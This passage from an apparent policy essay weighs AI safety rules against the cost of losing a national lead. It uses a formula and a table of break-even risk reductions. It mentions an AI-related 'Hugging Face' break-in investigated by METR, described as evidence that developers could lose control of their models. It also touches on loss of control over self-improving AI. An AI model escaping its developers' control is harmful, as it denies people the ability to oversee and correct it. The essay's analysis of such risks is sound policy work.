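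Of the proposed rules, the FRONTIER Act would have had the best chance of helping. Its continuous outside assessment could have allowed someone without a stake in OpenAI's schedule to see the warning signs in May. Its minimum requirements for safety plans could also have included better isolation of dangerous tests. Neither provision would have been certain to work. METR's investigators found the records hard to search even though they knew an attack had happened, so an assessor who didn't know what to look for could easily have missed the signs.

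METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Because these investigations follow an accident, they could prevent only later ones. One of the investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

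The publicly known damage from the break-in was far below what California's law treats as catastrophic. The break-in is therefore stronger evidence about how likely developers are to lose control of their models than about how bad the result would be. Accidents can also delay a company, and a forced pause of a few weeks would set it back more than tests and audits would.

### Putting the two sides in one formula

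Let Δ*p* be the amount by which a rule lowers the chance of some harm, and *H* the size of that harm. Let Δ*q* be the amount by which the rule raises the chance of losing the lead, and *V* the value of keeping it. The rule is worth its competitive cost when:

Δ*p* × *H* > Δ*q* × *V*

The formula leaves out ordinary costs, such as higher prices and products that reach customers late.

Suppose a package of tests and audits adds 2% to training costs and so shortens the lead by three days. If being ahead matters at some future moment, the package eliminates the lead only if it would otherwise have been under three days at that moment. If that lead is equally likely to be anything from zero to 14 months, with an average of seven, the chance that it is under three days is 3 in 426, so Δ*q* is about 0.7 percentage points.

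If losing the lead would be exactly as bad as the harm, the package has to lower the chance of the harm by more than 0.7 points. With a 5% chance of catastrophe in the absence of rules, it would have to prevent about one catastrophe in seven. The next table repeats the calculation for longer delays and other values of *V*:

| Time American developers lose | Lead worth a tenth of the harm | Lead worth the same as the harm | Lead worth ten times the harm |
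|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.07 points | 0.7 points | 7 points |
| 30 days | 0.7 points | 7 points | 70 points |
| 90 days | 2.1 points | 21 points | No reduction is enough |

The result in this example depends mainly on the ratio of *V* to *H*. In the first row, depending on that ratio, a rule may need to prevent only one catastrophe in 70 to be worthwhile, or it may not be worthwhile even if it prevents all of them. The delay from the rule matters less here, because estimates for tests and audits range only from a few hours to about a week. The middle case is uncertain too, because nobody has measured how much these tests and audits would lower the risk.

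A high value for the lead is hard to defend in this example. The three-day delay matters only when the two countries are almost level, and China would then be ahead by three days at most. If leads are temporary, the United States loses very little by being three days behind. It loses a great deal only if the first country to reach some threshold keeps its advantage, and self-improving AI is the main reason to think that might happen. But if AI does improve itself, losing control of it could be a disaster for everyone, so *H* is also very large. People who consider the lead decisive for this reason therefore can't base their estimate of the harm on today's accidents.

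In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a rival's victory is never worse than a disaster, so the value of the lead (*V*) never exceeds the harm from a disaster (*H*). Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment could still be right in that model, but only if rules cause long delays or do little to prevent disaster. For smaller harms, such as another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the lead could easily be worth at least ten times as much as the harm. A rule aimed only at those harms would have to cause very little delay or be very effective to be worthwhile.

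Longer delays are harder to justify. If the lead and the harm count equally, a 30-day halt to research has to lower the chance of catastrophe by at least seven percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who puts the risk at 5% therefore can't justify the halt, but someone who puts it at 20% and thinks the halt would halve it could. Each figure in the table falls by half if any delay to American developers also delays Chinese developers by half as long.
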